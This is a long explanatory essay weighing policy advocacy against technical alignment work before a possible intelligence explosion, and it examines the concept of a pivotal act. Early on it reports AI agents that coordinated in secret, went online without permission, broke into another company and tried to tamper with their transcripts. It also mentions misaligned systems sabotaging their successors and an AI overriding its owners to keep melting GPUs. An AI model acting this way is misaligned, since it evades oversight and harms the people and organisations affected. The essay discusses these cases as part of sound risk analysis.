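# Influencing governments or working directly on AI before an intelligence explosion, and what the idea of a pivotal act adds to the choice

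## The choice and the terms needed to state it

People who worry about where artificial intelligence is heading can work directly on the technology or try to influence governments, which have power over everyone within their borders but usually take a long time to use it. The choice is hardest for those who think AI systems may soon take over the work of improving AI, because both kinds of effort would then have only a limited time to produce results.

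An organisation with ten staff and three years of funding could brief legislators and officials, research how to make AI systems do what their developers want, or try to do both with five people on each. A donor with one cheque to write and a researcher with two job offers face the same choice.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, made this choice publicly. It had put technical research first since 2013, but its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy change. Its staff explained that they had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the technical problem in time, and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about governments agreeing to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. MIRI could therefore prioritise policy even if it thought such an agreement was unlikely, as long as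 it thought the research was less promising.

### Alignment, transformative AI and the intelligence explosion

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. It is separate from ability, since a very able system can pursue the wrong thing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each isolated from the others. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into another company, Hugging Face. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions.

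Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition depends only on the AI's effects, not on how it works or whether it resembles a human mind.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so progress speeds itself up. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in the 1960s. Chan and colleagues describe the modern version as a loop in which AI systems get better and faster at AI research, giving a company the equivalent of a larger research staff, which then builds better systems. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. Once AI systems can do this work at expert level for about what today's systems cost to run, a single company's existing computing power could sustain the equivalent of millions of researchers. Software improvements matter most here because a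 company can use a better system for research almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

The loop speeds up or fades depending on what economists call the returns to research effort, written *r*. Each discovery makes the research workforce more productive, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas.

- If *r* is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades.
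- If *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at a steady rate.
- If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as that stays true.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after AI had taken over all of the research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half.

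A shortage of computing power for experiments could stall the loop, though the evidence on this is mixed. Training a frontier model can also take three months or more, however capable the researchers are. The estimates of *r* rest on limited data and simplified models, so they are better grounds for taking an intelligence explosion seriously than for making predictions about it. Many people in the field do not accept that the possibility should be taken seriously. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes researchers as divided on the risks, the timing and whether an intelligence explosion is possible at all, and Naam (2026) makes a sceptic's case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

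An intelligence explosion and transformative AI may not arrive at the same time. Chan and colleagues point out that even systems far beyond human ability would have to wait for laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulators before they changed much outside computing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a fairly short delay and think advanced AI will probably drive a century of technological development in less than a decade.

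### A deadline that neither route sets

Most of what anyone could do about an intelligence explosion would have to be done before it began. Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would outpace normal policymaking and that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so governments would have to prepare them in advance.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They add that this comparison understates the problem, because it speeds up people along with technology. A closer comparison would keep the century's technology on its original schedule but have everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They think some measures, including agreements to share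 power and the reform of slow institutions, are feasible only before the explosion starts.

Technical work also has a deadline, though perhaps a less strict one. As people drop out of AI research, they lose the chance and the expertise to find faults in it, and a misaligned system could sabotage the successors it helps to build. But AI systems could also speed up safety research along with other work, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. They would help a parliament much less. How much they would help researchers depends on whether the researchers can trust them, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to use AI systems to oversee other AI systems.

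The date of an intelligence explosion depends mostly on how much computing power a few companies can buy, how well their systems do research, and how hard competition pushes them. People briefing legislators and people doing alignment research do not set this date, except through pacing, a deliberate limit on the speed of frontier AI development across companies or countries. An agreement on pacing would delay the explosion, but its supporters have to secure it before the explosion would otherwise begin.

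This makes lead time, the time from starting an effort to its having an effect, the most useful number in the comparison. A law that takes four years to pass and enforce does nothing about an explosion that begins in two, and neither does a four-year research programme. Since nobody knows when the explosion will begin, a plan also has to allow for its assumed date being wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects plans that assume the crucial events will come after 2027, as well as plans that fail without a fallback if those events do come later.

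### What the two routes cover

The institutional route means trying to change what states and state-backed organisations do. ControlAI, a campaign group that has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in four countries, takes this route. The technical route means research and engineering on AI systems themselves, including alignment research and tools for testing, monitoring and containing those systems.

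"State-backed organisation" is a wide term, and the bodies it covers differ a great deal in what they can do:

- **Ministries** draft laws, set budgets and negotiate with other countries.
- **Defence and intelligence agencies** have secret information and the attention of heads of government. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, has called for independent evaluators to get access to AI updates before their release, as Magyar Nemzet reported in *A mesterséges intelligencia jelentette veszély valós* (2026).
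- **National laboratories** do research for the state, sometimes in secret, as the American nuclear weapons laboratories do.
- **AI security institutes** test models and advise ministers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside a government department, and the United States has a counterpart called CAISI. Neither should be confused with a regulator such as the EU AI Office, whose power to enforce binding rules on frontier AI dates from 2 August 2026 on the timetable given by Founders Pledge, which advises donors.
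- **Companies working under state direction** count as well. A company that merely obeys the law or sells to the government does not, and that leaves out the leading American developers as they now operate. The Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The two routes are defined by the work someone does, not who employs them, and people at AISI do both kinds. An engineer there who builds a better method for catching deceptive models is doing technical work on a government salary. The institute's directors are on the institutional route when they take the results to a minister.

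### Where the routes compete, and where they help each other

The competition is easiest to see in money. A 2026 post addressed to donors, *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, compares some grants from the previous year. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, gave about $36.6 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, and nearly $40 million to the training fellowship MATS. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while eleven large technology companies spent over $105 million. The contrast is real, but the post overstates it by counting only three policy grants among Coefficient Giving's 158 for the year. A commenter named several more, and the post's author conceded that searching the list for the word "policy" was a poor method.

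American tax law also makes it cheaper to fund research than lobbying. Donors can deduct gifts to charities, which may lobby only within limits, but not gifts to groups that may lobby freely. The post estimates that giving $1 million to a research charity costs a donor with an income of $5 million about $659,000 after the deduction. For the same cost, the donor could give about a third less to lobbying. The post argues that lobbying is so short of funds that the smaller sum still does more good, which is plausible but depends on how well the lobbyists spend it.

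People are harder to move between the routes than money is. When MIRI posted its new strategy on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader wondered whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge could switch to policy and outreach, which may need quite different skills. People with policy experience can also struggle to move into AI safety. A commenter on the donor post, with five or six years of experience in advocacy and lobbying in Britain, had seen only one or two suitable vacancies in the field in six to twelve months of looking. A ten-person organisation that changes route may well have to replace some of its staff.

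Credibility is scarce in a different way, because work on one route can reduce a group's credibility on the other. According to the donor post, Coefficient Giving could legally fund lobbying groups but is wary of politically charged advocacy because of the risk to its reputation. Technical groups probably face a similar problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, could study research inside Anthropic this autumn because Anthropic invited it. A group campaigning for a law that Anthropic opposed might not be invited.

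The routes also help each other. Technical findings can influence a government. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI directors De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) briefed the prime minister on the growing risks and wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times quoted this passage in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Governments, in turn, often help technical work by funding it. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British Budget committed another £500 million to a package that includes testing frontier AI, far more than any donor in the comparison above.

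### Reach against speed

A legislature can bind every company in its territory, including those that would never comply voluntarily, and an elected government has a legitimacy in making such decisions that a private group lacks. But institutions take a long time to act. For example, Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. The leaders' summit is not until November of that year, and he has acknowledged that the world cannot wait for it.

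A small technical team can start work and change direction within a week, but it has no authority over anyone else. A company can ignore the team's method if it slows a product down or cuts into profits. The donor post concludes that without legislation, every advance in safety is in effect optional.

People with far more influence than a ten-person team also face this problem. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), among them Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks both the technical and the governance tools for pacing. Both are needed, because a government can hardly enforce a limit on automated research it cannot detect, and detection is of little use until somebody has agreed to a limit. The signatories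 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. The request commits nobody to using them, but it does show that people who run the technical work at leading companies do not think they can set a common speed by themselves.

### The steps of the decision

As of December 2026, AI systems do much of the work of AI research, while people still direct it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents had a 46% success rate in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes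 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The ten-person organisation's decision then has seven steps. Their order saves effort, because a plan that would change nothing even if it succeeded does not need a forecast.

1. Test whether the plan would change the outcome if it worked. The most demanding version of this test asks whether the plan amounts to a "pivotal act", a term from the Arbital wiki for an action that decisively improves how things turn out.
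2. Estimate how much time is left before an intelligence explosion.
3. Estimate how fast anyone can move a government to act.
4. Judge what would follow if a state, once persuaded that AI matters, decided to run the development itself.
5. Judge what technical work would have to achieve, and whether it could do so in the time left.
6. Decide who should take a decisive step, and whether one actor may take it without the consent of the others it affects.
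7. Divide the money, the people and the credibility between the two routes.

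## Deciding whether a plan is a pivotal act

A plan is worth funding only if its success would change how things turn out, but a "pivotal act" must meet a much stricter standard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, introduced the term in 2015 on Arbital, a wiki where he wrote about alignment. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), Raemon, who writes on the forum LessWrong, recalled not hearing the term until 2020, then hearing it often after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. Raemon suspected that most people had inferred its meaning from context without reading the definition.

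### The definition and the 2021 change

In Arbital's *Pivotal act*, Yudkowsky defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. An action can be important without meeting this standard. Curing cancer would save millions of lives, but Yudkowsky doesn't count it because it would not stop a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, from taking over afterwards. He also excludes making a billion dollars on the stock market. The opposite of a pivotal act is an existential catastrophe, which makes a large negative difference a billion years later.

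"Pivotal" used to cover both good and bad events, which caused confusion. Someone who asked how hard the easiest pivotal act would be could get a misleading answer, because destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it. In November 2021 an editor changed the page, with Yudkowsky's agreement, so that "pivotal" refers only to good events, ones that "decisively settle a win, or drastically increase the probability of a win". A drastic increase in probability is enough, so an act can be pivotal even if everything could still go wrong afterward.

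Whether an act is pivotal depends on its results, not on anyone's intentions. As Johannes C. Mayer pointed out in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (2023), eating ten bananas in a minute would count if it somehow prevented anyone from ever deploying a misaligned AI. People can therefore misjudge their own plans, because calling a plan a pivotal act before carrying it out is always a guess about how the world would respond.

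### Stopping every rival project

Many people use the term more loosely, to mean using AI to stop all rival AI projects. The usual example is an AI that melts all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train their models. The two senses overlap, because Yudkowsky's list of potential pivotal acts includes preventing hostile superintelligences. But some pivotal acts in his sense don't interfere with anyone, and stopping rivals is not always pivotal. A commenter on Mayer's post argued that an AI that melted the GPUs and then switched itself off would not qualify, since people would build more. It would have to keep melting them until the world was in a better position, while the owners (presumably including several governments) tried to stop it.

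The strict sense does not require force either. Mayer thinks a global institution that regulated AI effectively would count. Another commenter disliked the word "act" because it suggests that one deed has to remove all the risk, when people and AI systems might reduce it gradually over months or years. Mayer answered that any series of steps can be given one name, and that what matters is a very high probability that the series works.

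This is logically fair, but it leaves out a practical difference. A plan that needs the consent of forty parliaments can fail at many more points than one that a single team carries out, even if both have a one-word name. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Andrew Critch, who objects to acting alone, calls a change a pivotal act if a single institution imposes it and a pivotal process if many actors bring it about together.

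Raemon complained that people were using "pivotal act" for anything that would delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, by a few years or decades. A reply under the post said a delay could qualify if somebody had a plan for using it. If that plan would succeed as long as humanity survived for six years after AGI arrived, six years would be enough. Without such a plan, the delay has to last until the problem is solved, and nobody knows how long that will take.

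### Why Yudkowsky guards the term

Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning he deliberately keeps it narrow because people will want to stretch it. He expects them to do so after critics show that a project matters less than its supporters believed, when the supporters reply that it could still be relevant through some strained chain of possibilities. Three of Arbital's worked cases are especially useful for choosing between plans.

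In one plan, researchers confine an AI they do not trust so that it can output only proofs of theorems they chose in advance, written in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. Software checks each proof and then discards it. People learn only that the theorem is provable, so the AI has almost no way to influence them. But nobody knows of a theorem that would save the world by turning out to be provable. The system might help alignment research by advancing mathematics, but it would be one of many contributions to mathematics, and the race to build more powerful AI would continue as before.

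Yudkowsky allowed that someone might find a cleverer use for the machine, and said MIRI would then make it a high priority. He went further in a debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which the LessWrong user azsantosk quoted in *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* (2022). He said that if a machine-readable proof of one theorem would save the world, he would switch to building theorem provers at once. He thought such a system might need much less understanding of goals and people than an AI that acts in the world, which would make it easier to build safely.

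azsantosk tried to supply the missing use. A mathematical AI would earn a vast sum, perhaps $100 billion, through discoveries in areas such as finance and materials science. The money would pay for an international intelligence agency that looked for dangerous AI research, and the agency would build support for a ban. A commenter noticed that these were really two plans, one for getting rich and another for spending the fortune on saving the world. That seems right. Only the ban would change the situation, and its supporters could try to raise the money from a billionaire or a government without waiting for the AI.

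The theorem prover is no longer hypothetical, since AI systems now prove research-level theorems. Yudkowsky's list of insignificant events includes even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and his verdict on theorem proving has held up so far, since the theorems AI has proved have not solved alignment. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), a LessWrong discussion of AI's effect on the profession, one contributor with a background in alignment research estimated that three times all the alignment work of the past two decades would still not come close to a solution. The post that began the discussion reported that senior mathematicians were leaving for frontier AI companies, many without having thought about the risk for five minutes. These moves probably bring the deadline closer, if they affect it at all.

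In another of Yudkowsky's cases, a funder who fears that advanced AI will wipe out humanity offers grants for "AI safety". Applicants are tempted to propose papers they know they can finish, such as one on how self-driving lorries will put truckers out of work or who is liable when a factory machine crushes a worker. An applicant can always connect the truckers to the funder's concern by arguing that unemployment could slow economic growth, that slower growth could make countries more hostile to each other, and that this hostility could make it harder to prevent an AI arms race.

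Each step in that chain is possible. Yudkowsky objects that many other things affect economic growth, and many things besides growth affect whether countries get on, so the paper's effect on the arms race is tiny. He calls this a bait and switch, because the applicant gets the funder's attention by invoking human extinction and then spends the money on something else. He accepts that the harder research might fail, but that would justify the trucking paper only if the funder had no other neglected and workable project with a larger effect.

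The third case qualifies as a pivotal act. An AI limited to carrying out commands builds a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. Its operators upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives each of them about 27 years of working time per day. (Whether anyone could make an AI safe enough for this job is a technical question.) The researchers still have to solve alignment and may fail, so uploading them does not save the world by itself. Yudkowsky nevertheless counts it as pivotal because it changes what the outcome depends on. The researchers had been racing everyone else at equal speed, and now they have almost unlimited time to check their work.

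He also compares the uploads with what would have happened otherwise. Without the AI, there would have been none. The trucking paper, by contrast, adds to a large literature on employment and growth that would exist anyway.

### The card deck

In Yudkowsky's simple model, someone deals from a deck with a few aces, which stand for superintelligences, and many other cards, which stand for less powerful AI systems. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a catastrophe. The dealing continues until an ace comes up or some other card stops it.

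The model was partly a reply to people who said that companies would build voice assistants because customers wanted those and not general AI. A voice assistant is an ordinary card. However many of them companies deal, the research continues and the aces are still in the deck. Arbital gives verdicts on several special cards:

| What the card does | Yudkowsky's verdict |
|---|---|
| Permanently prevents any ace from appearing | Astronomically significant, though not necessarily good |
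| Raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% | Pivotal |
| Raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% | Highly desirable, but not pivotal |
| Makes the dealing 1% faster or slower | Not significant |
| Adds or removes an ordinary card | Not significant |

The uploaded researchers are meant to be the card that raises the chance of a red ace, the good outcome, from 10% to 90%. More cards are dealt after it, so a black ace could still turn up. This card changes the odds of a good outcome from 1 to 9 to 9 to 1, which multiplies them by 81. Going from 50% to 51% multiplies them by about 1.04. Yudkowsky does not say how large an increase between these two makes a plan a pivotal act, so people could argue at length about whether a plan that raised the chance of a good outcome from 40% to 55% qualifies.

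From the cases and the cards, a ten-person organisation can draw a test for its own plans. It can ask whether success would change one of the main things that determine the outcome, or add one more contribution to many others. To answer, its staff need to know what would happen if they did nothing and how many other people are already working towards the same result.

### Applying the test to governments

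Yudkowsky wrote very little about governments on Arbital, so applying his test to them takes some interpretation, and he might not accept every verdict here. One case is clear, because his example of a "big common pool" is the friendliness of nations toward each other. A project to improve relations between the United States and China, in the hope that they will then agree on AI, therefore fails the test, because trade disputes, elections and military incidents also affect those relations. The project could still be a good use of money without being decisive.

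He called a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies a borderline case, but didn't explain why. One plausible reason is that such a government could stop everyone else from building a superintelligence and then build a bad one itself.

An enforced worldwide halt to frontier AI development resembles the card that prevents any ace from appearing. Yudkowsky's caution about that card applies here too, because a permanent halt would rule out good superintelligence as well as bad. A halt's value therefore depends partly on whether people could lift it once they had solved alignment. If they could, and if it held for long enough, a halt looks pivotal in the strict sense, so the institutional route can qualify as a pivotal act, at least at its most ambitious. MIRI has pursued roughly this kind of halt since 2024.

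National laws are harder to classify because their effects depend on the nation and on what the law does. If a country with no frontier developers passed the strictest law in the world, development would continue elsewhere. If the United States stopped its own companies, that would remove the leading developers, but the effect would last only until developers in other countries caught up. Supporters may answer that an American law would make a worldwide agreement more likely. This is an indirect argument of the sort Yudkowsky warns about, but American consent is one of only a handful of necessary conditions, far fewer than in the trucking case, because no worldwide halt can work without the United States. A law that committed the country to a halt if others joined would therefore come close to being a pivotal act, while a law that made companies report accidents would not, however useful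 the reports were.

A voluntary accord between the leading companies falls short of being a pivotal act for a reason Yudkowsky gave in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, which a commenter quoted under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026). Over time, weaker and weaker actors, with a smaller share of the world's computing power, become able to build dangerous AI. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they only delay the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide. An accord also binds only the companies that sign it, for as long as they choose to comply. The commenter thought that a treaty would still help a great deal. In the card model, an accord slows the dealing. Yudkowsky dismisses a slowdown of 1% but gives no verdict on one of 50%, which could matter very much if people used the extra time well.

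An advisory post almost never qualifies as a pivotal act. A minister hears from companies, civil servants, other ministers and the Treasury, so even a good adviser is one source of advice among many. The exception would be a government about to make a critical decision without any technical advice, because the adviser, like the uploads, would then provide something that would not otherwise exist. The AISI directors' letter to Burnham shows how much advice can do in more ordinary conditions. A new Cabinet committee is more than most advisers achieve, but it falls far short of raising a 10% chance to 90%.

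Most technical work fails the test as well. Mayer complains about people who reject pivotal acts and offer mechanistic interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) instead. Understanding the models might be an important part of a solution, but it is not the same as making it impossible for anyone to build a misaligned AI. If one company uses a better method for catching deceptive models, that is one contribution among many, as an adviser's briefing is. The test therefore gives no general reason to prefer government or technical work, but it helps identify the few ambitious plans in each.

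### What the test is worth to a small donor

Yudkowsky concedes on Arbital that people would not need this reasoning if they could reliably estimate how much each plan raises the chance of a very good future. He thinks they probably cannot, so he offers the distinction between pivotal and non-pivotal acts as a substitute.

A plan can be worth funding even if it isn't pivotal. A donor with $50,000 cannot fund a worldwide halt or fifty uploaded researchers. The best thing that donor can do may be to raise the chance of success by a tiny fraction of a percentage point, which will never be pivotal but could still be an excellent use of the money. The card that adds a full percentage point, which Yudkowsky refuses to call pivotal, delivers an eightieth of what the pivotal one does, yet almost any donor should be delighted to pay for it. Comparing such small gains takes expected-value arithmetic,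 which belongs with the question of how to divide the effort.

The test works better as a check on grant applicants' claims. If an applicant cites human extinction as the reason to fund a paper on factory liability, the donor can ask what else affects the outcome and how much the paper would add. The donor can then judge the paper by the good it is likely to do, which may be considerable, without crediting it with preventing extinction.

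### Does the concept distort the problem?

Some people who work on AI risk would rather drop the term than protect its meaning. One of them, commenting on Raemon's post, argued that the term draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and encourages people to think up heroic ones. The commenter called this a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's phrase for swapping a messy, ambiguous problem for a tidy one that turns out to be harder. In the commenter's view, reducing the risk from AI is messy, whereas inventing a story about nanobots that destroy GPUs is clear and satisfying, but carrying it out may be close to impossible. The commenter also challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years.

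The commenter's example was a nuclear power station. Engineers make one safe with many layers of protection, so that a failure in one place does not spread. Heroism can help in an emergency. For example, armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the plant. But most of a power station's safety does not come from heroism, and the commenter expected the same of AI.

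Another participant defended the concept, arguing that AGI destroys the world by default and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future unless people deliberately do something large along the way. On this view, a general rule that heroics seldom work doesn't help in the one situation that is an exception, because people can't use the rule to recognize that situation. The lack of past examples also proves little, since nothing like AGI has happened before. The defender denied that thinking in terms of pivotal acts makes the problem harder, and said that it makes the difficulty easier to see, while people who keep their plans vague can stay hopeful because they never have to work out the details.

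The critic replied that smooth paths to safety may well exist. For example, aligned systems may perform better, which would give developers a commercial reason to work on alignment, though the critic did not think this would be enough. Much of the disagreement is about whether many small improvements can add up to safety. If AGI is as dangerous by default as the defender believes, partial measures may all fail together. If it is less dangerous, or if people get several chances to correct mistakes, the power station is the better model. The comments do not settle how dangerous AGI is by default, and the defender mostly asserts that it would be catastrophic without arguing for it.

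Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, rejects the concept of a pivotal act even though he accepts that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that aligned AI systems could lower the risk in several ways at once, none of which has to be pivotal on its own. They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up opportunities that a misaligned AI might have exploited to grow.

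Christiano also objects that many of Yudkowsky's examples have an AI company gaining overwhelming power and then using it for something modest, such as restricting access to powerful computers. A company with that much power could impose whatever order it liked, and existing states would rightly see it as a threat to their survival. Christiano thinks that getting the same restrictions through ordinary policy influence would be an unusual success historically, but he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives humanity overall. He admits that he does not know the details of government well. Even so, he makes a good point against anyone who dismisses the institutional route as hopeless and then relies on something that looks harder.

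Raemon replied to the critics that people who dislike the concept should stop using it rather than redefine it. He was unsure that the all-or-nothing framing was necessary, but he wanted to keep the idea that people have to get out of the period of acute risk somehow. Many plans sound helpful but would not achieve that even if all of them worked. He was willing to count plans that could succeed as part of a larger set, and the critic agreed that it was worth asking what safe end a plan implies. This milder version suits a ten-person organisation better than Yudkowsky's. Its staff do not have to save the world themselves, but they should be able to describe a set of efforts that would, and say what that set would lack without theirs.

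### How much time a pivotal act would buy

Several of the best-known pivotal acts are meant to gain time. Thomas Cederborg (2024) argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* that they might not gain much, even if everything technical goes well. In his scenario, a group of people with artificially enhanced intelligence launches a limited AI that uploads them, permanently removes the threat from every rival project, and keeps the group calm and sane. They have unlimited time to decide what a final, far more powerful AI should aim for. A majority can vote to launch that AI, or to take away a member's vote in case an enhancement has gone wrong.

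The group tries each new enhancement on only a quarter of its members. After the upload, the most recently enhanced quarter realise that the enhancement has changed their values. These members will probably lose their votes if the others find out, so their best chance of influencing the final AI is to get it launched quickly, using an existing design that nobody has examined properly. They are also the cleverest members of the group and probably the most persuasive, so there is a rush even though no outside rival is left.

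Cederborg gives a real example of a flaw in such a design that went unnoticed for years. Yudkowsky had proposed that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. One published version of this proposal, which settled disagreements through a kind of simulated parliament, gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others.

The scenario is elaborate, and Cederborg accepts that every added detail makes it less likely. He uses it to refute the claim that nothing of the kind could happen, which requires only that the scenario be possible. A simpler version in the same post is more convincing. In it, ordinary people control the limited AI, and launching the final one takes two thirds of the vote in a referendum. One side has that support today but loses a little every year, so it has a reason to launch before it falls below two thirds.

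Some readers objected to the post's original title, which said that a pivotal act AI might not buy a lot of time. One argued that anything that fails to buy ample time is not a pivotal act by definition. Another replied that uploading the fifty researchers is a pivotal act even though they might fail, and the first reader accepted this. Cederborg still changed the title because he had not meant to imply that launching the limited AI was good.

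His argument applies to a worldwide halt at least as well as to uploads. Some of the governments enforcing a halt would expect to lose an election or influence over the body that monitored compliance. Such a government might prefer to restart development while it still had a say in the result. Anyone proposing a halt therefore has to explain what would keep that government in the agreement, as well as how researchers would use the time.

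## Estimating how much time is left

A plan that could change the outcome can still fail if it is carried out too late. To judge that risk, a donor or a ten-person organisation has to estimate when AI systems will take over AI research and how fast progress will be after that. A fairly simple model can estimate the speed, but the date is a matter of judgement, informed by recent data that people interpret very differently.

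### The feedback model

Forethought, a research nonprofit, published several papers in 2025 on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI's algorithms and training data without needing more chips. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines whether this could happen. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) examines how far and how fast it would go.

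In the model, *r* measures the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Software efficiency doubles when developers can reach the same performance with half the computing power. If *r* is 2, doubling the total effort makes software four times as efficient.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers find the easier ideas first, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. Twice the workforce does that work in half the time, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

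| *r* | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | First three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 6, 4.2 and 3 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 6, 6 and 6 months |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 6, 12 and 24 months |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, including the one where progress explodes. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises a common objection from Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who show that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and conclude that an explosion is less likely. Rising costs do count against an explosion, but they rule it out only if they rise faster than the AI workforce grows.

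When *r* is 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into about 20 months. No software can improve without limit, so the model must break down before then, and Davidson and Houlden include an estimate of how far software is from its limits. The total time for all the doublings still shows how much depends on *r*. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* for three subfields that range from 1.2 to 1.9. At 1.9 the total is 21 months, and at 1.2 it is more than four and a half years. Nobody has measured *r* well enough to say which is closer. The two Forethought papers also draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

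Davidson and Houlden guess that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one. They measure those years at recent rates, which include the gains from buying more chips, but they count only software gains during the explosion. Any growth in computing power during that time would speed up progress further.

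### What could stop the loop

The model treats research as if it needed only researchers, but experiments also need computing power and training runs take months. Eth and Davidson think researchers could get around both limits. They note in their summary that algorithmic improvements have historically reduced the computing power that training runs and experiments need. The same software progress that speeds up research could therefore also shorten the waits.

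That answer is reasonable if developers use the savings to run the same experiments faster. If they use them to train bigger models, as they mostly have so far, they will still wait about as long for results. A million AI researchers may also get in each other's way or try the same ideas. Davidson and Houlden account for this with a separate term for diminishing returns to parallel work.

An intelligence explosion might still happen if the software loop stalls. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes two slower loops, in which AI systems design better chips and then help to manufacture more of them. Both involve factories, so they would probably give governments more warning.

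### The evidence from late 2026

OpenAI published the most discussed evidence in November. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and measure its errors on text it has not seen as a "loss". *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, releases the company's record of this loss on its own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the latest models below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text has risen from about 37% to more than 45%.

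Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once the company upgraded to one with a loss of about 0.76, although this gain looks small next to the difference in ability between GPT-3.5 and systems that solve famous mathematical problems. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

The loss has fallen much more steeply in 2026 than in the years before, but this doesn't show how much faster AI as a whole is improving. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they are almost three years apart. Models improved enormously in those years, mostly because developers taught them to reason step by step after pretraining, which doesn't reduce the loss. The philosopher Toby Ord has also raised the possibility that the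 shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI held back only a small amount of text for the test and may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces.

A bigger reason to doubt that the curve shows an explosion in progress is that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and spending on computing power. It attributes a smaller part to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. A feedback loop would need AI's share of the acceleration to be large and growing. The record does indicate that stronger models are arriving sooner than the trend up to 2025 implied, which should bring forward the date at which AI can do the research. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

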